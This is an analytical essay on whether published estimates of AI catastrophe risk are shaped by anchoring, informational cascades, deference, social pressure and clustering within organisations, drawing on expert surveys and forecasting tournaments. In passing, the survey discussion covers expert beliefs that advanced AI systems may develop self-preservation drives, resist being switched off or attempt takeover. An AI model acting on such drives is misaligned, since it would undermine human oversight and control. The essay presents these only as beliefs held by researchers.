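Someone who sits down to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe has usually seen several published estimates already. Even an irrelevant number can pull on the next number a person gives. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. People who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw 65 gave 45%. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. One can measure the strength of this anchoring by comparing the gap between the answers with the gap between the numbers on the wheel:

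(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

The groups answered as if everyone had moved 36% of the way from their own estimate to the wheel's number.

Suppose anchoring is equally strong for AI risk. A reader whose own evidence supports 30% sees a published estimate of 5%, arrives at 21%, and publishes it as 20%. The next reader's evidence supports 2%, but after seeing the 20% this reader arrives at about 8% and publishes 10%. When each person reads only the previous figure, the first number quickly loses influence. Its weight in the third reader's estimate is 0.36³, or about 5%.

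A famous estimate has a more lasting effect because everyone reads it directly. If the whole field started from the same 5%, the gaps between people's estimates would shrink to 64% of their original size, and the pull towards 5% would become part of the error they share. But if half the field started from 5% and the other half from 50%, anchoring would push the two halves apart. Anchoring can therefore narrow or widen the spread, depending on how many famous estimates there are.

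### How a cascade starts

Copying can also be reasonable for each person but bad for the group, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In a simplified version of their model, researchers announce in turn whether a risk is "high" or "low". Each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and hears all earlier announcements.

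1. The first researcher's evidence points to high, so she says "high".
2. The second researcher's evidence also points to high, so he says "high". If it had pointed to low, the two pieces of evidence would have cancelled out, and he would have gone with his own.
3. The third researcher's evidence points to low. Each earlier announcement multiplies the odds of high by 1.5 (60/40), and her own evidence divides them by 1.5. That leaves odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of high, so she says "high" too.
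4. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have said "high" whatever her evidence was. He learns nothing from her and faces the same choice that she did, as does everyone after him.

Everyone's answer now depends on the evidence of just two people. The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong answer is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%. That's lower than the 40% error rate of a person working alone, so each follower is right to follow. But if 101 researchers had each voted according to their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

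This result occurs only if researchers announce their views coarsely. If they had stated exact probabilities, the first would have said 60%, the second 69% and the third 60%, and everyone could have seen that the third had found contrary evidence. Risk estimates fall between coarse announcements and exact probabilities. "10%" is more informative than "high", but when people round to a few favourite numbers or say only "above 10%", small pieces of contrary evidence don't show in their estimates.

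Bensinger has suggested a different kind of cascade, which affects who publishes estimates. If the first person to publish one happened to be an optimist, other optimists might feel freer to publish theirs and pessimists less free. Readers would then see a run of low numbers even though nobody had changed their mind.

### The figures that later estimates cite

A few figures come up again and again when people discuss the risk.

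| Year | Source | Figure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks | 5% (median) | superintelligent AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 5% (median) | "extremely bad" long-run outcome of machines that outperform humans at every task |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | 1–10% | "severe, even existential" catastrophe within 100 years |
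| 2020 | Toby Ord | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years |
| 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | 5% and 10% (medians) | extinction or disempowerment, from AI in general and from losing control of it |

All of these estimates lie between 1% and 10%, although they refer to different events. Researchers may have reached similar numbers independently, or they may have borrowed from one another. Ord openly borrowed part of his estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), he started from the expert community's view that AI had roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century, then added his own judgment of the danger that might follow.

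Ord's figure then became a reference point for others. When Joseph Carlsmith defended his own estimate in 2021, he named Ord's 10% and the two survey medians from 2008 and 2016 as the public estimates most salient to him. Carlsmith calculated his estimate from his six premises, so his knowing these figures doesn't prove that they influenced him. Michael Aird, the forum user whose all-things-considered estimate was about 4%, wrote that it came partly from an older guess about catastrophes with other causes, and that this guess was "based on basically nothing" and perhaps on a wish to be consistent with Ord.

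Figures can also change meaning as people reuse them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Ord's one-in-six total for all risks as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's total also included existential catastrophes that people survive.

The 2022 survey had the widest audience. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists ten places that cited it, five of them in The New York Times. One was an essay by Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, who wrote that half of over 700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. Of the 738 people who answered some part of the survey, only 162 answered the question with the 10% median. Another 149 answered a more general question, with a median of 5%. The essay's claim wasn't far off, since 48% of respondents gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, but its readers saw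 only the higher of the two medians.

That publicity came between the 2022 and October 2023 surveys, so comparing them gives a rough test of anchoring. If AI researchers had anchored on the published 5% and 10%, their answers should have been closer together in 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, the standard deviation on the general question was 22.1 percentage points in 2022 and 23.0 in 2023. On the question about losing control, it was 26.2 in 2022 and 26.0 in 2023. With so few answers in 2022, a modest narrowing would be hard to detect, but a strong one should have been visible. Answers to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes fit anchoring better, because the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38% while the median stayed at 5%, but a real change of opinion among the more worried researchers would produce the same pattern.

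Lists of famous people's estimates create another problem, because a reader who sees only one list may not be able to tell whether a number is an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Geoffrey Hinton's figure as 10–20%, drawing on Wikipedia and a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* also draws on PauseAI's list but gives his figure as 50%. Hinton has said that he personally thinks the risk is above 50%, but that 10–20% is plausible once he takes other people's opinions into account.

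*The Economics of p(doom)* also works backwards from published estimates. It splits the risk into four component probabilities, for which its authors know of no expert estimates, and assigns them values that roughly reproduce the published totals. One set of values gives 48%, to match Hinton's 50%, and another gives 20%, to match Dario Amodei's 10–25%. The paper presents these scenarios as illustrations, but anyone who later treated the 48% as independent confirmation of Hinton's figure would be counting his opinion twice.

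### Lower bounds and round numbers

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Bensinger complained that giving only a lower bound leaves readers "anchored to the lowest number in your range". He understood the appeal, since a lower bound is easier to defend and often high enough to justify the work, but it doesn't tell readers what the writer expects.

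Bensinger also objected that 80,000 Hours' range of 1–10% was too low. In his survey four years later, 58% of the safety researchers at leading organisations gave estimates above 10%. Lower bounds are still common among published estimates, and a reader who remembers Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" as "10%" may underestimate how worried Hubinger is.

Low estimates may be distorted in a different way. In a forum discussion, an employee of 80,000 Hours said they had ended up near 5% because they found the arguments of more worried people fairly persuasive, but then lowered their estimate because of doubts about those people's social environment. Another user replied that 5% seemed to stand in for "can't rule it out". This user hardly ever saw estimates of 0.1% or 0.001%, although the factors involved are uncertain by orders of magnitude.

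If the second user is right, the effect on the spread could be large. Someone who believes 0.1% but writes 5% shifts their estimate by 4.0 in log-odds, over two thirds of the full range at the 2026 summit. Ordinary rounding has a much smaller effect. Rounding 22% to 20%, for example, shifts an estimate by only 0.12.

Bensinger published the individual answers to his 2021 survey, so we can count how often safety researchers chose particular numbers. The table leaves out the respondent who gave intervals.

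| Answer | Risk from too little technical safety research | Risk from AI not doing what its deployers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| Other multiples of 5% | 11 | 18 |
| Anything else | 11 | 12 |

The five numbers at the top account for 34 of the 86 answers (40%), and multiples of 5% account for 63 (73%). If people had picked whole numbers from 1 to 99 at random, the shares would have been about 5% and 19%. So safety researchers round a lot, but few of them used 5%. Only two gave less than 5% on the first question (3% and 1.9%).

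AI researchers in general seem to use 5% more often. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of them gave at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome and 37.8% gave at least 10%. So 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%, and most of them probably wrote 5%, because people seldom write 6% or 7%. The question may have encouraged this by asking for five probabilities that added up to 100%. AI researchers are also willing to write zero, as a quarter of them did in 2022. The remark about "can't rule it out" may therefore be true of AI researchers, but there is little sign of it in Bensinger's data.

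Shared round numbers are not evidence of copying, because two people who separately arrive at 18% and 22% will both write 20%. The ten respondents who gave 10% on the first question gave answers from 5% to 50% on the second, so they can hardly have taken a whole view of the risk from Ord along with the number. Only 4 of the 86 answers were 5%, the best-known survey median at the time, which suggests that safety researchers weren't simply repeating what AI researchers had said. A cluster at a number that isn't round, such as 17% for Ord's one in six, would be much better evidence of copying, but nobody in Bensinger's survey gave 16% or 17%.

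### Whom people defer to

The best data on deference concern when advanced AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a collaborator, McCaffary, asked users of two forums popular with the AI safety community to rank the three people they deferred to most on this question, and 91 replied (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on when such AI might arrive. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, and the rest were well behind.

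Clarke had expected less variety and fewer people who relied on themselves. Both findings are evidence that the community thinks independently, but there are reasons to discount them. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so someone who defers to all three has consulted fewer than three independent sources. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names defer to the popular ones. One commenter noted that people like to think they have their own view, so the survey may only show whom they claim to defer to.

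One respondent, for example, later said they had probably listed their own view, but that they actually had intuitions picked up from the people around them and some disagreement with other people's methods. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced the respondent through people they knew, although the respondent wouldn't have given those forecasts so much weight on a first reading.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample statements, including "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". A reader of the post hoped the survey would uncover deference cycles, in which A relies on B, who relies on A. Both people may then grow more confident even though no one has added evidence.

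It's unclear how much of this applies to risk estimates. Checking a forecast like Cotra's requires working through a long technical report, which is a good reason to borrow the date. Risk depends more on broad judgments that people may feel able to make for themselves. But there is even less data to check those judgments against, which might make people more likely to rely on someone they trust. The respondents were also self-selected forum users, who may defer more than full-time safety researchers do.

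### Pressure on the stated number

Someone may have an independent estimate and still hesitate to state it. A respondent to the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues remembered feeling odd about giving 65% to things that they expected reputable peers to put at only 10%. They gave their true figure anyway, partly because they believed the survey was anonymous. The median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI did turn out to be 10%, matching their guess about their peers.

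If many people felt this unease and gave in to it in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than signed ones. Bensinger's results seem to fit this, since they were about the fourth highest of some 15 estimates that Aird had collected, but Aird noted that the three earlier anonymous surveys had come out lower. The person who had given 65% replied that only the 2020 survey was a fair comparison, and its list of answer options may have lowered the results. Aird's evidence therefore weakens the idea that public estimates are too low but doesn't refute it.

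Pressure can also push estimates up. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who thinks probabilities of 70% or more within our lifetimes are probably mistaken, felt pressure from friends and colleagues to accept an argument that Carlsmith's method is biased towards low answers. The 80,000 Hours employee who had discounted other people's high estimates also saw a risk that people who expect this discount might inflate their numbers to offset it. The user who had made the remark about 5% doubted that anyone does this. But if some researchers feel pressure to sound moderate and others to sound alarmed, public estimates could be more spread out than private ones.

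### How to test experts for anchoring

A researcher who moves towards a published figure may be anchoring on it, or may reasonably think that its author knows something. To tell these apart, an experimenter could randomly assign safety researchers to five groups and then ask everyone the same precisely worded question:

- the first group sees no number beforehand;
- the second sees a low number and is told that a computer picked it at random;
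- the third sees a high number with the same explanation;
- the fourth sees a real low estimate with its author's name;
- the fifth sees a real high estimate with its author's name.

A random number provides no evidence about AI, so any difference between the second and third groups' estimates would be due to anchoring. If the fourth and fifth groups' estimates differed by more than that, even though the numbers they saw were equally far apart, the extra difference would come from deference or social pressure. Having half of each group answer under their own names would help distinguish deference from social pressure.

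Experts are hard to test for anchoring because they have already seen the famous figures and remember their own past answers. One of Bensinger's respondents said their 5% was anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier. An experimenter could avoid this problem by asking about an event for which nobody has published an estimate, such as a failed AI takeover that kills over a million people.

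There are also few safety researchers to recruit. Suppose the 59 people who answered the summit survey were split into two groups, one given a random number of 5% and the other 50%. If anchoring were as strong on the log-odds scale as it was in the wheel experiment, the two groups' answers would differ by about 1.1 in log-odds. An experiment of that size would probably detect the effect if answers varied as much as they did in the summit survey. Detecting an effect half as strong would take around 190 people.

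Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI safety researchers. In the closest test, college graduates gave far lower estimates when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Grace and colleagues think expertise and quantitative training might protect AI researchers from such a large shift. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, which makes it less likely that a few more examples of rare events would drastically lower their estimates.

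*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the reasons people had given, and could revise their own ratings. Because everyone saw both the numbers and the reasons, the study can't separate anchoring from persuasion. Grace's team could test for anchoring alone by adding a random number to some versions of its questions in a future survey of AI researchers.

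## How estimates group by organisation and outlook

Researchers talk to their colleagues every day but see published estimates only now and then. McLean chose to interview people partly because many of the field's opinions aren't written down and come up only over lunch at AI labs and coworking spaces. If researchers take their estimates from the people they have lunch with, the range within each workplace or social circle should be narrower than the wide range across the field.

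### Variance between and within groups

One can test this by splitting the variance of everyone's estimates into two parts:

total variance = Σ (nₖ/N)(mₖ − m)² + Σ (nₖ/N)vₖ

N is the number of people and m is their average estimate. Group k has nₖ members, whose estimates have average mₖ and variance vₖ. The first sum is the variance between groups, which is large when the groups' averages are far apart. The second is the variance within groups, which is large when colleagues disagree.

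The table shows two ways of dividing six hypothetical people between two offices. Their estimates are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds, or 5%, 12%, 27%, 73%, 88% and 95%.

| Seating | Office 1 | Office 2 | Variance between offices | Variance within offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar estimates together | 5%, 12%, 27% | 73%, 88%, 95% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 5%, 73%, 88% | 12%, 27%, 95% | 0 | 4.7 |

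The total variance is 4.7 in both rows, but differences between the offices make up 86% of it in the first row and none of it in the second.

The average estimates of small groups differ a little by chance, even if membership is unrelated to people's views. If we assign N people to g groups at random, differences between groups account for an average of (g − 1)/(N − 1) of the variance in estimates. A share well above that shows that people in the same group tend to agree, though they may have agreed before they met. A share close to it is evidence against conformity, because colleagues who disagree as much as strangers do probably aren't copying each other much.

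### Employers in Bensinger's survey

Bensinger's 2021 survey is the only survey of safety researchers that published individual answers alongside respondents' employers. For his question about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, he reported a mean answer of 80% among MIRI staff and 21% among OpenAI staff. Respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had a mean of 28%.

These averages are based on few people. Only five of the 44 respondents named MIRI as their employer, and 17 named none. Before the results came out, a commenter on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* tried to forecast a mean for each organisation, but decided this was not very meaningful because they were unsure who had replied.

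The table below comes from the individual answers, leaving out the respondent who gave intervals.

| Employer named | Answers | Lowest and highest | Mean | Standard deviation in percentage points | Standard deviation in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 66% and 98% | 80% | 14 | 1.4 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 10% and 56% | 27% | 19 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2% and 30% | 21% | 11 | 1.1 |
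| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6% and 50% | 35% | 18 | 1.1 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15% and 63% | 39% | 24 | 1.1 |
| None | 16 | 3% and 95% | 45% | 31 | 1.8 |

Among the 27 people who named an employer, differences between organisations account for 55% of the variance in log-odds, compared with 15% expected by chance. The figure is 56% for Bensinger's other question, about too little technical safety research. So where people work is a good guide to their estimates, but almost entirely because of MIRI. Without its five staff, the shares fall from 55% to 9% and from 56% to 15%, and chance alone would give 14%.

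The calculation doesn't support Bensinger's impression from his chart that organisations disagreed a fair amount even without MIRI, although with only 22 people it could easily miss a moderate difference. The kind of work people do explains even less. Among respondents who described themselves as technical or strategy researchers but not both, the difference between the two groups accounts for under 2% of the variance.

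Colleagues also disagree a lot. If every organisation had the same average, the standard deviation among the 27 would fall only from 1.7 to 1.1. MIRI's answers are the most spread out of any named organisation's in log-odds, although they look close together in percentage points, because 66% is odds of about 2 to 1 and 98% is 49 to 1. On the question about technical research, MIRI staff ranged from 26% to 98%. Such differences would be unlikely if everyone there repeated one number, though five people are too few to show much about how far MIRI staff in general disagree.

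The Oxford institute's answers fall into two groups, with six between 10% and 15%, four between 40% and 56%, and none in between. That could reflect two separate circles of colleagues within the institute. But different readings of the question may explain part of the gap, since one of the four high answers came from the respondent who would have said about 15% under a narrower reading.

Six of the twelve answers of 60% or more came from people who named no employer. If all six worked at MIRI, 11 of the 17 people there who received the survey replied (65%), compared with about a third of the other recipients. That is possible, but it's more likely that some of the six worked elsewhere.

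Forum users later argued about whether only MIRI's circle was nearly certain of catastrophe. One attributed this near-certainty largely to deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI. Another replied that many people at OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere also had very high estimates, and guessed that 35% of full-time alignment researchers would say more than 80%. Bensinger pointed out that only 3 of the 27 technical researchers in his survey (11%) had given an answer that high on either question, and at least two of them were at MIRI. So the near-certain group was small in 2021 and probably centred on MIRI.

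When one organisation differs this much from the rest, a survey's average depends on who is invited to take it. Clarke and colleagues wrote to eight organisations that Bensinger didn't, and left out OpenAI and DeepMind. If MIRI staff had made up as small a share of Bensinger's 27 respondents with a named employer as they did of Clarke's respondents, the mean answer among those 27 would have been 29% instead of 37%.

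### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

People may also group by how they picture the technology. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, so the results describe AI experts in general. Respondents rated how well they knew certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

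Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two groups. People who regard AI as a controllable tool think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also want advanced AI sooner. People who regard AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

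| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. If so, at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that we can always turn AIs off. The three professions hardly differ on self-preservation, which is central to the agent outlook.

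Correlated beliefs don't show that experts form two separate camps. If experts lay on a smooth scale from relaxed to worried, with most near the middle, their views on the same statements would still be correlated. Evidence for two camps would have to show that few experts fall in between. Field's ratings also aren't probabilities, so we can't use them to work out how much of the spread in risk estimates the two outlooks explain.

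Respondents who knew more about safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people are also more likely to seek out that research, and newcomers to a group may pick up its vocabulary and conclusions together. One of the four concepts, coherent extrapolated volition, comes from Yudkowsky, so knowing it is partly a sign of having read MIRI's work. Some of the links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation) correlated at −0.23 with thinking that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

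Field also tested whether reading changes people's minds. Respondents read one of four passages (three warnings about AI or other technologies, and one ordinary news story about AI) and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. A short extract is also a weak substitute for years of reading.

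William Leiss and Richard Smith also group people by outlook in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*. They sort public estimates by whether each person thinks outside control of AI is enough, could be enough with effort, is inadequate, or can't work because alignment is unsolvable. This helps show the reasons behind an estimate, but it would be a poor basis for splitting the variance. Anyone who thinks alignment is unsolvable will almost certainly give a high estimate, so the groups would be far apart by definition, whether or not their members had ever influenced each other.

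### Companies and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who used to work at one, and nine in academia. The interviews were mainly about whether AI will automate AI research, which 20 of the 25 named as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

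Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive. Interviewees generally said that their colleagues agreed with them. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so these reports are weaker evidence than the colleagues' own answers would have been.

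Interviewees gave several reasons for the divide. Company researchers had watched the technology improve first-hand and seen earlier objections proved wrong. "Deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. A PhD student said that an academic who brings up an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while someone at a company described leaders who encourage staff to discuss it.

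That is direct testimony of social pressure, and the pressure differs between the two settings. But the sample is small, and Field and colleagues didn't randomly select the 182 people they invited. They used an AI model to sort the interviewees' positions for their charts. The divide is about how fast AI will improve, so we can't infer from it whether people at companies give higher or lower risk estimates. In Bensinger's survey, OpenAI staff had the lowest average risk estimate of any named organisation.

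### Circles that cross employers

A circle can include several organisations, or only part of one. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog finds views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated", as if they spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. The user describes two especially influential circles. People in the first, which includes MIRI, the forum LessWrong and campaign groups such as PauseAI, give high risk estimates and want to stop or pause AI development. People in the second, which includes Redwood Research, the evaluation group METR, Anthropic and Constellation (a shared office in Berkeley), prefer practical safety techniques and working with AI companies. Another circle has formed around the research group Epoch, whose members tend to expect slower progress and to be optimistic about alignment.

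One commenter objected that the claim about correlated views seems difficult to disprove. Comparing the variance within groups with the variance between them would test at least part of it, and another commenter came close to proposing this. They considered Google DeepMind's safety team and the Constellation scene similar enough to count as one cluster, and bet that people differ more within such clusters than between them. Bensinger's data would support a similar bet about the organisations other than MIRI, since 91% of the variance among them lies within organisations. However, the data are several years old and include no one who named DeepMind.

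Even if scenes make their members think alike, aog considers them useful. A scene shields people from pressure to defer to outsiders, which lets them develop ideas that would seem strange elsewhere. Some conformity within scenes could therefore help the field keep a wider range of views.

At the February 2026 summit, the answers had a second cluster above 50%, which might be a camp. The answers also lean high in log-odds, where the upper quartile is 1.1 from the median and the lower quartile is 0.7, so the percentage scale doesn't fully explain the lean. But the cluster may have other causes, since people favour 50% as a round number and respondents disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. The organisers' summary doesn't break the estimates down by employer or circle, but it does relate them to the year in which each person expected AI that could automate over 90% of jobs. Those who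 expected it sooner gave somewhat higher estimates, but the correlation was −0.25, so the expected date accounts for about 6% of the variance.

The two groups' risk estimates overlapped a great deal, but their priorities differed more clearly. People who expected such AI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while people who expected it later leaned towards putting in fewer.

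The complaint that the summit's organisers had invited people partly for sharing an outlook came from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit. He identified that outlook with the effective altruism movement, Constellation and Trajan House, an office building in Oxford. An organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the survey had shown that leaders hold a wide range of views. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this answer missed Kulveit's point, because other groups worry about existential risk too. He listed five:

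- the circle around MIRI;
- the circle around PauseAI;
- academic machine learning;
- people who study safety among many AI systems or in society at large, among whom he counted Kulveit and himself;
- Anthropic's circle.

One attendee guessed that about two and a half of the five groups were decently represented. Ngo cared more about whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI's circle and Dan Hendrycks from academic machine learning. He didn't know who had been invited, but expected the summit to do moderately well by that standard.

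If Kulveit is right that the 59 respondents came mostly from one circle, estimates within that circle range from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds. That is wider than the spread within most of the organisations in Bensinger's survey. The circle might still share priorities and assumptions, but its members would not be conforming to a single estimate.

### Why members of a camp agree

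When members of a camp give similar estimates, there are at least four possible explanations. The camp may attract and hire people who already agree with it. Its members may have seen the same evidence, such as results from unreleased AI systems. They may share a set of connected beliefs about how AI will develop and what could go wrong. Or they may conform to their colleagues' estimates.

A single survey can't distinguish between these four explanations, because they all produce the same gap between groups. The explanations differ in what they predict about people who join, leave or change employer.

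| Explanation | Newcomers | People who leave | People who change employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and self-selection | Already agree with the group when they apply | Keep their estimate, or leave because it had changed | Pick an employer that suits the estimate they have |
| Common evidence | Move when they see the evidence, and can point to it | Keep their estimate until the evidence is out of date | Add the new employer's evidence to the old |
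| Common model | Change many connected beliefs along with the number | Keep the model | Change slowly, as new arguments persuade them |
| Conformity | Move towards colleagues' number without new reasons | Drift away from the number | Move towards the new colleagues' number |

Selection alone might explain MIRI's high estimates. Suppose a person's chance of working there is proportional to the odds they give of catastrophe, so that someone at 80% (4 to 1) is 12 times as likely to join as someone at 25% (1 to 3). If we weight the 38 numerical answers from Bensinger's other respondents this way and average them in log-odds, we get 85%. The actual MIRI average, also in log-odds, is 87%.

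The match is less impressive than it looks, because three answers of 90% or more carry nearly two thirds of the weight. They came from people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at MIRI. The same rule gives 43% if we use only the 22 respondents who named another employer. In that case, either selection would have to be much stronger, or something must have raised people's estimates after they joined.

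Hiring could also make views more uniform within other parts of the field. Ngo finds it very plausible that the rest of the effective altruism movement will mainly supply recruits to Anthropic. If the company mostly hires people who already share its outlook, its staff could agree with each other without any pressure at work to do so. The people left behind would also agree more with each other, because those with Anthropic's outlook would have gone.

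Conformity within organisations can't have been extreme in 2021 unless people's original views were very far apart. If everyone in Bensinger's survey had moved halfway towards their organisation's average, the standard deviation within organisations would originally have been about 2.3 in log-odds, compared with 1.8 among respondents who named no employer. If they had moved a quarter of the way, it would originally have been only 1.5, so the data are consistent with mild conformity.

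Nobody seems to have tracked how safety researchers' estimates change as they join, leave or switch employers. The four former company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had mixed views about how clear the path to automation is. Conformity could explain this, if people drift away from the company's view after leaving, but so could selection, if doubters are more likely to leave. An OpenAI employee in Bensinger's survey, who had worked in the field for about six years, said their estimates had barely changed in the last two. Someone at Open Philanthropy who hadn't worked on AI for about four years answered 35%, the same as the organisation's average. Most of the researchers surveyed by Clarke and colleagues had lowered their estimate for a scenario involving a single hostile system since joining the field, but this could be due to evidence, argument or conformity.

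Organisations could collect better data cheaply by asking new staff for an estimate and their reasons before their first day, a year later, and again after they leave. An outside researcher would have to run the survey and keep the answers confidential, since people might not tell a new employer their real views. Bensinger could have made part of this comparison in 2021, because he sent his survey to people who had recently left OpenAI as well as to current staff, but the published answers don't show which respondents had left.

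## Whether discussion brings estimates together

People who conform easily should have closer estimates after a long argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice put people with very different risk estimates in contact for weeks or months and strongly encouraged them to persuade each other. Both times, their estimates hardly converged.

### The tournament and its sequel

The organisers of the 2022 tournament paid participants to persuade one another and to predict one another's forecasts. After months of debate, the AI specialists' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes the tournament's most puzzling scientific question as why rational forecasters didn't converge after exchanging millions of words.

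Some participants had mundane explanations. Superforecasters and experts began to argue with each other only after months of other work, when many people were tired and posting in the forum was optional. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Outside readers suspected that few of the experts could make the case for AI risk well.

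The institute tried to fix these problems in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the participants. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

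Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants a median of 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk.

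Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not disempowerment.

| | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
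| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The sceptics' mean moved slightly away from the concerned group. After eight weeks, the lowest estimate in the concerned group was still higher than the highest estimate among the sceptics.

Debate explains only some of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4, rather than anything a sceptic had said. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five moved towards the concerned group by raising their estimates, four moved away by lowering them,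 and one corrected a typing error.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the two sides failed to converge. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and thought competition would make AI companies careless. However, people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

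The recruitment made convergence harder. A superforecaster whom the 2022 debate had persuaded to go above 1% could not have joined as a sceptic, so the sceptics who did join had already heard the case and kept their low estimates. People in other fields also often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, and about 34% said they had, 24% said they hadn't and 41% said it was complicated.

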